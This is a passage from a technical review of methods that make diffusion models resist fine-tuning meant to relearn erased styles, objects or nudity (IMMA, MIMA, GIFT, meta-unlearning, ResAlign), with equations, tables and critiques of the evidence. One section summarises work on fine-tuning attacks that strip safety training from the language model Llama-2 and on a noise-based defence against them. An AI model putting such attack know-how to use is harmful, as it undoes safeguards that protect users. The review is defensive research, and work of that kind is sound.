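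The ablation is weak evidence about the size of the effect because it consists of example pictures for one pair of subjects. It also provides little evidence about the other causes, because full IMMA and direct maximization both have shared weights, no term for other concepts and no limit on the loss. The poor result for direct maximization does not show that full IMMA leaves the purse unharmed.

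### Which other concepts suffer most

Erasing a concept does the most damage to closely related concepts. Saha and colleagues tested this with 5,056 prompts that combined 79 everyday objects with adjectives for size, colour and material. They measured closeness by the similarity of the prompts' CLIP text vectors and by the number of adjectives that differed. On both measures, accuracy was lower for prompts closer to the erased one. After they erased "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair, whichever erasure method they used. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found that erasure degrades visually similar concepts and introduces visible flaws into their pictures.

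How far the damage spreads is less clear, but Bui and colleagues found that it is mostly limited to related concepts. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), erased one concept at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each class. A picture counted as correct if the right class was among a classifier's top five predictions. Erasing the English springer lowered the scores of the other four dog breeds but left almost all the classes outside the group unchanged. Erasing Van Gogh, Taylor Swift, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 classes. The pattern was the same on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

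Saha and colleagues' averages suggest wider damage. For all concepts outside the erased set, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and the detector. Most of these prompts name objects unrelated to the erased one, so damage to closely related concepts alone could hardly explain so large a fall. The results may disagree partly because of the scoring. A top-five score counts a distorted French horn as correct if the classifier ranks "French horn" fourth, whereas Saha and colleagues' prompts also required the right size, colour and material.

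Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Gradient overlap alone does not predict this asymmetry. The dot product $g_o\cdot g_p$ is the same in both directions, so equal ascent steps from the same weights should raise the other concept's loss equally, whichever concept is erased. Erasure is not plain ascent, and the damage was measured with classifier scores rather than losses, but the asymmetry is still a reason not to predict damage from overlap alone.

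Erasure also damaged concepts that the model already drew badly. The original model scored only about 60% on the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells) and the oboe, compared with nearly 100% on most classes. Both lost accuracy whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, however distant, probably because many pictures of them were only just recognizable and a small change could make them fail. If immunization works the same way, it could damage rare objects unrelated to the protected concept, and tests on familiar classes such as golf balls would miss this.

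Neither Zheng and Yeh nor *GIFT* reports how the damage from immunization varies with closeness to the immunized concept, but their results suggest that IMMA's damage spreads further than erasure's. Bui and colleagues' five groups each contain one of Zheng and Yeh's ten classes (English springer, garbage truck, French horn, church and cassette player). In Bui and colleagues' tests, erasing any of these five left most classes in the other groups nearly unchanged. Immunizing against the garbage truck, however, lowered accuracy on nine other classes by 38 points, though none of them are vehicles. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Zheng and Yeh counted only the classifier's first guess. By that stricter measure, erasure alone also lowers accuracy on other classes, but IMMA lowers it further.

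*GIFT* compares two models that were immunized against a plush tortoise and then fine-tuned on a bass guitar. The model immunized with IMMA learned the guitar less well than the one immunized with GIFT, an example of immunization making a distant concept harder to learn. A further experiment could test whether the damage is even greater for close neighbours. It would immunize a model against each of Bui and colleagues' five main classes and measure all 25 classes, first by prompting and then after a short fine-tuning run on each.

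## MIMA: protecting several concepts in one model

A developer would usually want to protect many artists and people, and each added concept could further damage the rest of the model. The simplest approach is to run IMMA once per concept, starting each run from the weights the last one produced. Zheng and Yeh tried this in a preliminary test with a castle, a chair and a guitar. After the three runs, Textual Inversion could not learn any of them, so the later runs had not undone the earlier ones. But Textual Inversion is the fine-tuning method that IMMA resists best, and Zheng and Yeh warn that protecting several concepts may degrade the model's other concepts more than protecting one does.

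The curvature estimate from the previous section suggests why. The damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Three runs that each move the weights equally far in unrelated directions triple the squared distance, so they do three times the damage of one run. If all three move the weights in the same direction, they do nine times the damage.

Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, repeated the test with a car, a castle and a guitar. They compared images from fine-tuned models with and without IMMA, and found that CLIP similarity dropped for other concepts as well as the protected ones. They now call sequential IMMA "not a promising approach". They also found that a model immunized only against Van Gogh's style still relearned Monet's and Picasso's. Their alternative is MIMA (Multi-concept Immunization against Malicious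 Adaptation), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025.

### One round of MIMA

MIMA keeps the two levels of IMMA but simulates fine-tuning separately for each of the $N$ protected concepts. A round has four steps:

1. Make one copy of the current weights $\theta$ for each concept.
2. Take one gradient step on each copy, lowering the noise-prediction loss on pictures of its concept. Copy $n$ becomes $\theta'_n=\theta-\alpha\nabla L(x_n,c_n;\theta)$, where $x_n$ are the pictures, $c_n$ the encoded prompt and $\alpha$ the step size.
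3. Merge the copies into a single model $\theta'$.
4. Take one step of size $\beta$ on the original weights $\theta$ that raises the merged model's total loss on all the protected concepts, using separately drawn pictures.

MIMA merges the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which process the words of the prompt, using a formula from Custom Diffusion, a fine-tuning method that can teach a model several subjects at once. For all other weights, it takes the plain average of the copies.

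For one key or value matrix, the merge looks for the matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_{W}\;\lVert C_{\mathrm{reg}}W-C_{\mathrm{reg}}W^{p}\rVert_F^2\quad\text{such that}\quad CW=O .$$

$W^p$ is the matrix before fine-tuning. The rows of $C$ are the word vectors of all the protected prompts. $O$ holds the keys or values that the fine-tuned copies compute for those words, with each copy supplying the rows for its own concept. The rows of $C_{\mathrm{reg}}$ are the word vectors of some regularization concepts. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The merged matrix must therefore produce the same keys or values for each protected prompt as that concept's own copy does, while changing the outputs for the regularization words as little as possible.

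The solution has a closed form. With $Q=C_{\mathrm{reg}}^{T}C_{\mathrm{reg}}$, it is

$$W^{\star}=W^{p}+Q^{-1}C^{T}\left(CQ^{-1}C^{T}\right)^{-1}\left(O-CW^{p}\right).$$

(The main text of the paper leaves out the inverse on the inner $Q$, but the constraint requires it.)

A small example shows how the merge differs from averaging. Suppose word vectors have three entries, the two protected words are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, $Q$ is the identity matrix, and $W^p$ is the single column $(1,1,1)$. Fine-tuning on the first concept gives $(3,1.5,1)$, and fine-tuning on the second gives $(0.5,2,1)$. The merge returns $(3,2,1)$, which keeps the first copy's output of 3 for the first word and the second copy's output of 2 for the second word. Averaging would give $(1.75,1.75,1)$, which changes both outputs to 1.75.

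Because the merge is a formula, the developer can differentiate it. The chain rule gives the outer gradient as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta'}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\theta'_n}\,\frac{\partial\theta'_n}{\partial\theta}.$$

From left to right, the factors describe how the merged weights affect the loss, how each copy affects the merged weights, and how the released weights affect each copy. The middle factor is $1/N$ for every averaged weight, and for the keys and values it follows from the closed form. The last factor includes second derivatives, which IMMA leaves out.

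### How this differs from IMMA

Unlike IMMA, which carries its simulated fine-tuning over from round to round, MIMA starts every copy afresh from the current weights and takes a single step, so the simulated attack stays weak. With one concept, the merge changes nothing. If both levels use the same pictures and plain gradient steps, a round then moves the weights to approximately

$$\theta+\beta\,g-2\alpha\beta\,Hg,$$

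where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the protected concept and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The last term, which favours places where the gradient is short, is twice as large as in the corresponding calculation for IMMA because MIMA differentiates through the inner step. But if $\alpha$ is small, the ascent term $\beta g$ dominates, and the round is close to the direct maximization that spoiled pictures of a purse in the IMMA experiments. One would therefore expect the damage to depend heavily on the step size and the number of rounds.

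The regularization concepts are meant to prevent such damage. Zheng and Yeh generated 200 regularization pictures, using the prompt "artwork" for styles, "object" for objects, and the category name, such as "cat" or "plant", for personal subjects. These concepts have limited influence, however, because the constraint $CW=O$ already fixes the keys and values for every protected prompt, and the outer level tests the merged model only on those prompts. As long as the constraint holds exactly, changing $C_{\mathrm{reg}}$ would not affect the outer loss or its gradient. The regularization does keep the merged model close to the original on other words, but that model exists only within the round, and the developer releases $\theta$ instead.

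The merging formula also uses only word vectors, so the 200 pictures must serve some other purpose. The instructions for Zheng and Yeh's public code describe them as images for "prior preservation", DreamBooth's term for extra training on pictures of a subject's general class. Such training could limit the damage directly if the code includes it, but the published algorithm has no separate term for it.

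### Protection in sets of two and three

Zheng and Yeh immunized Stable Diffusion 1.4 against random sets of two or three concepts, drawn from eight artists' styles, ten ImageNet classes and thirteen personal subjects. They used five sets of each size for each kind of concept.

For styles and objects, the MIMA paper first erased the whole set with UCE, then immunized the erased model and tested relearning with LoRA, much as in the IMMA experiments. For personal subjects, there was nothing to erase, so it tested one set of immunized weights against four fine-tuning methods (Textual Inversion, DreamBooth, DreamBooth LoRA and Custom Diffusion) and averaged the results. This is a harder test than IMMA's, in which the developer usually knew which method the user would choose. The average could still hide a failure against one method, such as DreamBooth, against which IMMA was weak.

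MIMA's two baselines are extensions of IMMA. Joint training pools the pictures of all the concepts and runs IMMA on them with DreamBooth as the simulated attack. Compose uses the merging formula but changes only the key and value matrices.

Their measure of protection is the mean SGR (MSGR) over the protected concepts in a set. The table gives averages over the sets, in per cent, calculated from the individual values. The relearning figures are from step 400 of LoRA fine-tuning with four images per step, and the figures for personal subjects are from step 40.

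| Concepts and measure | Joint training, all sets | Compose, all sets | MIMA, all sets | MIMA, sets of two | MIMA, sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, CLIP | 2.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Styles, DINO | 11.4 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Styles, LPIPS | 2.9 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 36.8 |
| Objects, CLIP | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| Objects, DINO | 4.7 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 48.1 | 34.2 |
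| Objects, LPIPS | 2.7 | 10.3 | 26.1 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Personal subjects, CLIP | 3.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Personal subjects, DINO | 13.9 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 18.3 |

MIMA has the highest average in every row. Its advantage is large for styles and objects but small for personal subjects, where joint training scored slightly higher on one set as measured by DINO. Forty steps is also a very short attack, and a user whose model had not learned a subject by then would keep training.

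An independent test of MIMA on styles gave a similar result. Li and colleagues measured a mean SGR of 20.8% on four groups of two or three artists under the original fine-tuning settings, compared with an average of 24.4% over all three measures in Zheng and Yeh's own style experiments. Protection weakened under the other settings Li and colleagues tested.

MSGR is an average, so it can hide a failure to protect one of the concepts. If two artists have an SGR of 60% and a third has 0%, the MSGR is 40%, even though the third artist has no protection. The lowest SGR in each set would be more informative, since anyone who wants to imitate a particular artist needs the protection to fail only for that artist.

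### What happened to other concepts

Zheng and Yeh measured generation quality directly for three sets of three objects. They used ResNet-50 to classify pictures of the protected classes after LoRA, and pictures of the seven other classes before and after immunization. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Protected classes, after LoRA | Other seven classes |
|---|---|---|
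| UCE only | 39.0 | 81.7 |
| UCE and joint training | 15.6 | 83.9 |
| UCE and Compose | 17.6 | 78.7 |
| UCE and MIMA | 1.4 | 77.1 |

MIMA prevented nearly all the relearning but lowered accuracy on the other classes by an average of 4.6 points, with losses of 0.8, 7.3 and 5.6 points for the three sets. Zheng and Yeh describe the accuracy with and without MIMA as similar, which is fair for the first set but understates the losses for the other two.

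Still, IMMA did 21 points of damage when it protected a single class, so MIMA appears to protect three classes with about a fifth of the damage. Much of that improvement may not come from MIMA itself, because Joint training and Compose, which both extend IMMA, also did little damage here. Joint training even left the other classes slightly better than before. These experiments started from models erased with UCE, whereas the IMMA experiments started from models erased with ESD, and the strength of the immunization may have differed too. Isolating MIMA's contribution would require running IMMA and MIMA on the same erased model, against the same class, until they gave equal protection.

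For personal subjects, Zheng and Yeh report only relative similarity. Their mean RSGR (MRSGR) averages each of RSGR's two similarities over several subjects. For MIMA it averages 4.7% by CLIP and 16.0% by DINO, compared with 2.6% and 6.3% for joint training and about 1% on both for Compose. Eight of Compose's 20 values are negative, meaning that in those cases immunization changed the pictures of other subjects more than those of the protected ones.

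Zheng and Yeh conclude that MIMA is better at preserving the ability to learn other subjects. But MRSGR, like RSGR, can be high even when the pictures of other subjects have become worse. It also increases with the strength of protection. If two methods changed the pictures of other subjects equally, the one that changed the protected subjects more would have the higher MRSGR. MIMA did protect these subjects more strongly, so its higher values could reflect that protection rather than a better-preserved ability to learn other subjects.

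### From three concepts to a real release

The experiments do not show whether the damage grows with the number of concepts. Zheng and Yeh report accuracy on other classes only for sets of three. From sets of two to sets of three, MIMA's average MRSGR falls from 17.1% to 14.9% when measured with DINO and hardly changes when measured with CLIP. Protection falls for objects and personal subjects but rises for styles. The sets contain different concepts, so the choice of concepts could explain any of these differences. A better test would start with one protected concept, add others one at a time, and measure the same unprotected concepts after each addition.

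The design suggests some limits. Each round needs a copy of the trained weights and an inner step for every concept, so memory and computing time grow roughly in proportion to $N$. Averaging also dilutes the simulated attack, because each copy's step counts for only $1/N$ in the averaged weights, or a hundredth with a hundred concepts.

The merging constraint can also become impossible to satisfy exactly. Word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, and a prompt fills 77 positions. If the constraint covered every position, ten prompts would give 770 rows, and no matrix could match arbitrary outputs for all of them. Covering only the words of each artist's name would leave room for a few hundred names. Even two full prompts can conflict, because they share the same start marker and their copies may map it to different outputs. An implementation therefore has to leave some positions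 out or accept an approximate match.

Zheng and Yeh's code accepts any number of concepts, but they tested at most three at once. Suriyakumar and colleagues' erasure experiments covered 100 celebrities, and a developer who wanted to protect working illustrators would have thousands of names to consider. Protecting three object classes lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, or about 1.5 points per class. If the loss grew in proportion, protecting 50 classes would lower it by about 76 points, nearly all of the 81.7% accuracy that the erased models started with. The loss could grow more slowly if the concepts were closely related and one change to the weights protected several of them, or faster if the changes for different concepts reinforced one another.

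## GIFT and other methods that add a preservation objective

The published objectives of IMMA and MIMA have no term for how well the model generates other concepts. GIFT, a July 2025 preprint from Georgetown University, adds one. During immunization, the developer keeps training the model on ordinary pictures, which can repair damage as it occurs. Two related methods, meta-unlearning and ResAlign, combine a similar term with concept erasure to make the erased concepts harder to relearn.

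### How GIFT trains a model

GIFT needs pictures $x_m$ of the protected concept with their encoded prompt $c_m$, and pictures $x_s$ of other concepts with prompts $c_s$. The developer alternates between two kinds of step. A preservation step changes all the weights $\theta$ of the image network and lowers the preservation loss, which is the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the other concepts:

$$L_{\mathrm{pres}}(\theta)=L(x_s,c_s;\theta).$$

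An immunization step changes only the cross-attention layers and lowers

$$L_{\mathrm{imm}}(\theta)=-L(x_m,c_m;\theta)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(z^{(j)},\nu^{(j)}\bigr).$$

Because of the minus sign, this step raises the noise-prediction loss on the protected concept, as IMMA's outer step does. The sum is a second loss, the noise loss. Here $z^{(j)}$ is the activation of layer $j$, the numbers the layer outputs when the network processes a picture of the protected concept, and $\nu^{(j)}$ is random noise with the same mean and variance. MSE is the average squared difference between the two, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the noise loss.

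*GIFT* presents immunization as a bi-level program with preservation as the inner level. Its pseudocode is simpler, with each iteration taking either a preservation step or an immunization step on the same weights. Neither step simulates fine-tuning on the protected concept, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether a user will choose LoRA or DreamBooth, but immunization also doesn't test whether either method could still learn the concept.

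### Why a bad output is not enough

The noise loss comes from work on language models. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that raising the loss on harmful text can spoil a model's output while leaving the knowledge behind it intact. Their argument uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input $x$, the activations $z$ inside the network and the output $y$,

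$$I(x;z)\ge I(x;y).$$

The output is computed from the activations, so removing information about the input from the activations also removes it from the output. However, information can remain in the activations even when it is missing from the output. If the last layers scramble something that the earlier layers have prepared correctly, a user only has to retrain the last layers to recover the information.

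Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on harmful question-answer pairs, then used a classifier to score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The weak attack in the table used 1,000 examples, and the strong one used 10,000 examples and a higher learning rate.

| Defence | Before the attack | After the weak attack | After the strong attack |
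|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Raising the loss on harmful text | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| The same, with a preservation loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| The same, with a preservation loss and a noise loss | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Raising the loss without the noise loss gave no protection against the strong attack. It changed mainly the last layers, while the version with the noise loss changed layers throughout the network. The defence stopped working when Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first third of the layers fixed while applying it, but fixing the last third made almost no difference. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that removal has to begin in the lower layers.

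The defence also changed scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 0.02, and the model learned five harmless tasks as well as before. However, Rosati and colleagues could still defeat it with higher learning rates and more data, or with harmful questions from a different collection.

These results may not fully carry over to GIFT, whose immunization steps change only the cross-attention layers. This is less restrictive than freezing the first third of a language model, because cross-attention layers appear at many depths of the image network. However, an immunization step can't change any activation before the first cross-attention layer.

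GIFT's noise loss also works differently from the original. For one entry $z_i$ of an activation, and noise $\nu_i$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z_i-\nu_i)^2\bigr]=(z_i-\mu)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are treated as constants, the loss is lowest when $z_i$ equals the mean. If a layer outputs 3 and 1, for example, both numbers move towards their mean of 2 on average, because the developer draws new noise at every step. Over many steps the activations become flat rather than random. Flat activations carry no information about the picture, so the loss could still serve its purpose. Rosati and colleagues compare the whole distribution of activations with that of noise, which would penalize flat activations. The main text of *GIFT* doesn't test the method without the noise loss, so it is unclear how much protection this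 loss adds.

### What the curvature term does

The Georgetown researchers also offer a mathematical reason why their alternating scheme should preserve other concepts better than simply adding the losses together. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the preservation loss, $g_I$ the gradient of the immunization loss and $H_I$ the matrix of second derivatives of the immunization loss, all at the current weights. A preservation step of size $b$ moves the weights to $\theta-b\,g_s$. There, the gradient of the immunization loss is approximately $g_I-b\,H_Ig_s$. After an immunization step of size $a$, the weights are therefore at about

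$$\theta-b\,g_s-a\,g_I+ab\,H_Ig_s .$$

This assumes both steps change the same weights. The paper's version covers only the cross-attention layers and leaves out how changes to the other layers affect the immunization gradient.

The first two changes are the ones the two steps would make separately. *GIFT* describes the last change as a correction that makes the immunization step "aware" of the preservation step, so that lowering one loss doesn't make the other harder to lower. It says this correction improves retention significantly.

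Within a single round, the term can help or harm other concepts. To first order, it changes the preservation loss by $ab\,g_s^{T}H_Ig_s$, whose sign depends on the curvature of the immunization loss. For example, consider a single weight with $g_s=1$ and $a=b=0.1$, ignoring the noise loss. If the loss on the protected concept curves upward with a curvature of 2, the immunization loss has a curvature of −2, and the term lowers the preservation loss by 0.02. If the ascent has pushed the weights to where the protected loss is levelling off with a curvature of −2, the immunization loss has a curvature of 2, and the term raises the preservation loss by 0.02.

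Over a longer run, the Georgetown reading is more plausible. Some immunization steps now come before preservation steps, which adds a matching term, $ab\,H_sg_I$, where $H_s$ contains the second derivatives of the preservation loss. Together, the two terms point along the gradient of $g_I\cdot g_s$, so alternating favours weights at which the two gradients agree more. At those weights, an immunization step does less harm to other concepts.

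But any alternating scheme would produce these terms, because the second of two gradient steps always starts where the first one ended. Adding the two losses and taking a single combined step each time would give nearly the same result. To second order, $k$ rounds of alternation contain $k(k+1)/2$ copies of $ab\,H_Ig_s$, and $k$ steps on the combined loss contain $k(k-1)/2$. For a thousand rounds, that is 500,500 copies against 499,500. Both methods produce the same number of copies of $ab\,H_sg_I$. The approximation won't be accurate over a thousand real steps, but it gives no reason to expect alternation to preserve much more than adding the losses does.

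The more likely reason GIFT retains other concepts better is that it trains on them. Running IMMA with the same preservation loss would test this, as would running GIFT with the losses added together. The main text of *GIFT* reports neither comparison.

### Results on objects

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the object experiments, the researchers took 26 objects from CustomConcept101 and generated 500 preservation images for each. They immunized the model with GIFT or IMMA, then fine-tuned it with DreamBooth. During fine-tuning, they tracked the CLIP score, which here measures how well an image matches its prompt, and LPIPS similarity to the reference photographs. They published the averages as curves.

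On the protected objects, GIFT generally scored between the ordinary model and IMMA. Its CLIP scores were about as low as IMMA's, and its LPIPS similarity was clearly lower than the ordinary model's. In some cases, such as the plush tortoise, GIFT's images matched the prompt even less than IMMA's did. The researchers describe their method as less aggressive but still effective.

The difference was much larger on harmless objects, where models immunized with GIFT scored close to the ordinary model and those immunized with IMMA scored much lower. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on the harmless object before scoring them, so the results are direct evidence about benign adaptability. The IMMA and MIMA experiments lack such evidence.

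*GIFT* is less informative about generation quality. It reports no FID and no classifier accuracy for other concepts, so we can't compare its damage with the 21 points of accuracy that IMMA lost on unrelated ImageNet classes. The preservation pictures came from prompts that name a category, and the main text does not list the categories. If they included guitars, the model's success in learning a bass guitar would be weak evidence that it can still learn concepts the developer had not thought to include.

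### Van Gogh and other styles

The researchers tested ten artists, using 20 generated pictures for immunization and 20 others for the attack for each artist. In the Van Gogh test, where ESD had failed by step 100 and IMMA had produced only noise, the model immunized with GIFT produced noise until about step 600. After that, its pictures closely resembled the training pictures but didn't show the cat specified in the prompt.

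Zheng and Yeh's simulated users trained for 20 epochs on 20 pictures, which is 400 steps at one picture per step. GIFT would have blocked the style for about that long. The pictures the model generates after that are a partial failure of GIFT, but they are of little use to the attacker, who already has the pictures the model is copying.

Ordinary overfitting may also partly explain why the model failed to draw the cat. The ESD model began to copy its training pictures too, and any model trained for hundreds of steps on 20 pictures is likely to memorize them. Someone with 200 pictures by the artist would have less trouble with overfitting, and might get a model that learns the style and can still draw the cat. The experiment doesn't show whether GIFT blocked the general style or only made it slower to learn than the individual pictures.

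The pattern was similar for the other artists. GIFT's pictures resembled the training pictures less than ESD's did and slightly more than IMMA's did, and they matched the prompt much less well than ESD's. The researchers see the limited relearning as an advantage, because a model that can still learn something from new pictures is better for harmless users. But a harmless user who wants a picture of her dog on a beach also needs the model to follow the prompt. The guitar experiment is better evidence on that point, since its prompt included a beach.

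### Nudity, and a gain from benign training

For nudity, the researchers used 20 pornographic pictures to immunize the model and another 20 to attack it. At 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the GIFT model still produced noise or failed pictures when prompted for explicit content, but it could learn a harmless concept. Only example pictures support these results and those of the LoRA test, in which an adapter restored the erased concept in an ESD model but not in one immunized with GIFT.

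The researchers then tried to improve the model's handling of harmless concepts by training it for another 1,000 steps on a generic prompt, such as "A photo of a barn and mountains". Quality improved, but the model also became more resistant to fine-tuning on the pornographic pictures, a result they do not explain.

This result is surprising because harmless fine-tuning often brings back erased concepts, as Suriyakumar and colleagues found, and could weaken immunization in the same way. The curvature calculation suggests one possible explanation. The immunization gradient contains the protected concept's gradient with its sign reversed, so where $g_I$ and $g_s$ agree, the protected concept and the harmless pictures tend to pull the weights in opposite directions. Lowering the loss on barns would then raise the loss on the protected concept. Measuring the two gradients before the extra training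 would show whether this happened.

In the language-model version, the defended Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.08 after the weak attack. When Rosati and colleagues trained it on a harmless task before the same attack, the score was at most 0.01 for three of the five tasks they tried, 0.08 for one and 0.27 for the other. Harmless training may therefore strengthen or weaken this kind of defence depending on the task. A developer could not rely on the gain without testing many harmless datasets.

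### Why the two groups disagree about IMMA

*GIFT* reports that IMMA makes harmless concepts harder to learn, whereas Zheng and Yeh concluded that it does not. Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Zheng and Yeh's measure, RSGR, can be positive even when the pictures of other subjects have become much worse. *GIFT* scores each model's pictures separately against the prompt and the photographs, which would reveal such a loss.

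The model version probably matters little, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same architecture, but the strength of the immunization could matter a great deal. In the object examples, the Georgetown researchers ran IMMA for 1,000 steps, the same number Zheng and Yeh give for their LoRA experiments. But the effect of those steps depends on the learning rate, which the main text of *GIFT* doesn't give. IMMA also produced pure noise on styles, which suggests a stronger setting than Zheng and Yeh's.

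Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's, and a weaker setting of IMMA might have protected about as well as GIFT with less damage. One could test this by immunizing models with both methods at several strengths and comparing how well each method preserves harmless concepts at equal levels of protection.

The object curves allow a rough version of that comparison. By CLIP score, the two methods protected about equally well and GIFT did far less damage, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from milder immunization. By LPIPS, GIFT protected less, and a milder IMMA might have done as well. I am more confident that IMMA can seriously harm benign adaptability than I am about the size of the gap between the two methods.

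### Meta-unlearning

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds a "meta objective" to an existing erasure method. Like IMMA, this objective simulates fine-tuning on the protected concept, but it also makes that fine-tuning damage related concepts needed to restore the erased one, such as skin in the case of nudity.

Let $L_m$ be the noise-prediction loss on the protected concept and $L_r$ the loss on pictures of concepts to retain. If $\theta'$ denotes the weights after simulated fine-tuning, the developer lowers

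$$-L_m(\theta')-\zeta\left[L_r(\theta')-L_r(\theta)\right],$$

where $\zeta$ weights the second part. For one fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, with gradients $g_m$ and $g_r$, this is approximately

$$-L_m(\theta)+\tau\lVert g_m\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_m\cdot g_r .$$

Lowering the second term shortens the gradient a user would follow, which slows relearning. Lowering the third makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so learning the protected concept raises the loss on the retained ones. GIFT may produce a similar effect as a by-product of its alternating steps, while Gao and colleagues aim for it explicitly. They measured the dot product in one cross-attention layer over 100 training steps and found a downward trend, though individual values fluctuated a lot.

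This method preserves retained concepts through the underlying erasure objective, which can include a term for them. The meta objective doesn't protect those concepts and is meant to destroy some of them, but only after someone fine-tunes the model on the protected concept.

Gao and colleagues tested the meta objective on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure settings. They measured FID and CLIP score on 10,000 captions of everyday scenes, then fine-tuned on pictures of naked women and measured the percentage of generated pictures that contained nudity. In the table, "E" is the erased model and "E+M" is the erased model with the meta objective.

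| Erasure | FID, E | FID, E+M | CLIP, E | CLIP, E+M | Nudity after 50 steps, E | Nudity after 50 steps, E+M | Nudity after 300 steps, E | Nudity after 300 steps, E+M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, strength 1 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 26.1 |
| ESD-u, strength 3 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 26.8 | 3.5 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| ESD, all layers, strength 3 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
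| SDD | 21.1 | 21.8 | 29.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 20.4 | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| UCE | 17.6 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 36.6 | 24.7 | 36.6 | 25.4 |
| RECE | 17.5 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 30.2 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 22.5 | 13.4 |
| Average | 19.0 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 28.9 |

On average, the meta objective hardly changed general quality beyond the effect of erasure. The original model has an FID of 16.7 and a CLIP score of 31.1. For the stronger ESD-u setting, another table in the paper lists the erased model's FID and CLIP score as the meta-unlearned model's, so the small differences in that row may not be reliable.

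The protection faded quickly. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, the meta objective had reduced nudity by 60% on average. After 300 steps, the reduction was 27%, and more than a quarter of the pictures contained nudity. This is much weaker than the protection *GIFT* reports over 2,500 steps, although the two groups used different pictures, model versions and measures. Simulating more fine-tuning didn't help Gao and colleagues either. Nudity after the attack was 26.8% with one simulated step and 32.4% with five.

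Gao and colleagues also checked that harmless fine-tuning doesn't trigger the destruction. They fine-tuned on pictures of a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree, and the model still generated good images. But none of these subjects is closely related to nudity, and closely related concepts are the most at risk. When they fine-tuned one model on pictures of naked women, its image for the prompt "woman" had no human features after a single step, and later images improved but stayed poor. Fine-tuning on swimwear photographs or ordinary portraits might cause some of the same damage, which the harmless dataset could not have revealed.

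### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, were mainly concerned with users who bring back unsafe content by accident. Their method, ResAlign, erases that content by lowering

$$L_h(\theta)+\lambda_1R(\theta)+\lambda_2\left[L_h(\theta')-L_h(\theta)\right].$$

$L_h$ is the noise-prediction loss on inappropriate pictures with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at generating them. $\theta'$ again stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and the last term penalizes any unsafe ability that the fine-tuning restores. The preservation term $R$ measures how far the model's noise predictions for a set of harmless prompts have moved from the original model's.

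To lower the last term, the developer has to know how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta'$. Working backwards through every fine-tuning step would take too much memory, so Li, Gu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning ends near where it started. They treat $\theta'$ as the weights that minimize the fine-tuning loss plus half the squared distance from $\theta$. The gradient $v$ that the developer needs then satisfies

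$$(H+I)\,v=\nabla L_h(\theta'),$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta'$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. They start with $v=0$ and replace it five times with $\nabla L_h(\theta')-Hv$. For a single weight with $H=0.5$ and a gradient of 1, the exact answer is 0.667, and the five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688. With a curvature above 1, the rounds would move away from the answer, but Li, Gu and colleagues report fast convergence in practice.

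The developer also varies the simulated fine-tuning by randomly choosing its data, loss, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. This variety could help immunization too, because IMMA simulates only one attack at a time and its protection weakens when the real attack differs. The assumption that the weights stay near their starting point is more realistic for a hobbyist who trains briefly than for someone determined to restore a concept.

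Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign stays safer after fine-tuning than earlier erasure methods, even when some of the user's pictures are harmful, and that it largely preserves general quality and personalization. Its preservation term, $R$, also avoids a weakness of GIFT's preservation loss, which can fall when the network memorizes the 500 preservation pictures, even if the network gets worse at everything else. $R$ is zero at the original weights and rises with any change in the predictions it measures, so memorizing pictures cannot lower it. However, $R$ still covers only the prompts that the developer chose.

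## CLAMP and a common test of three methods

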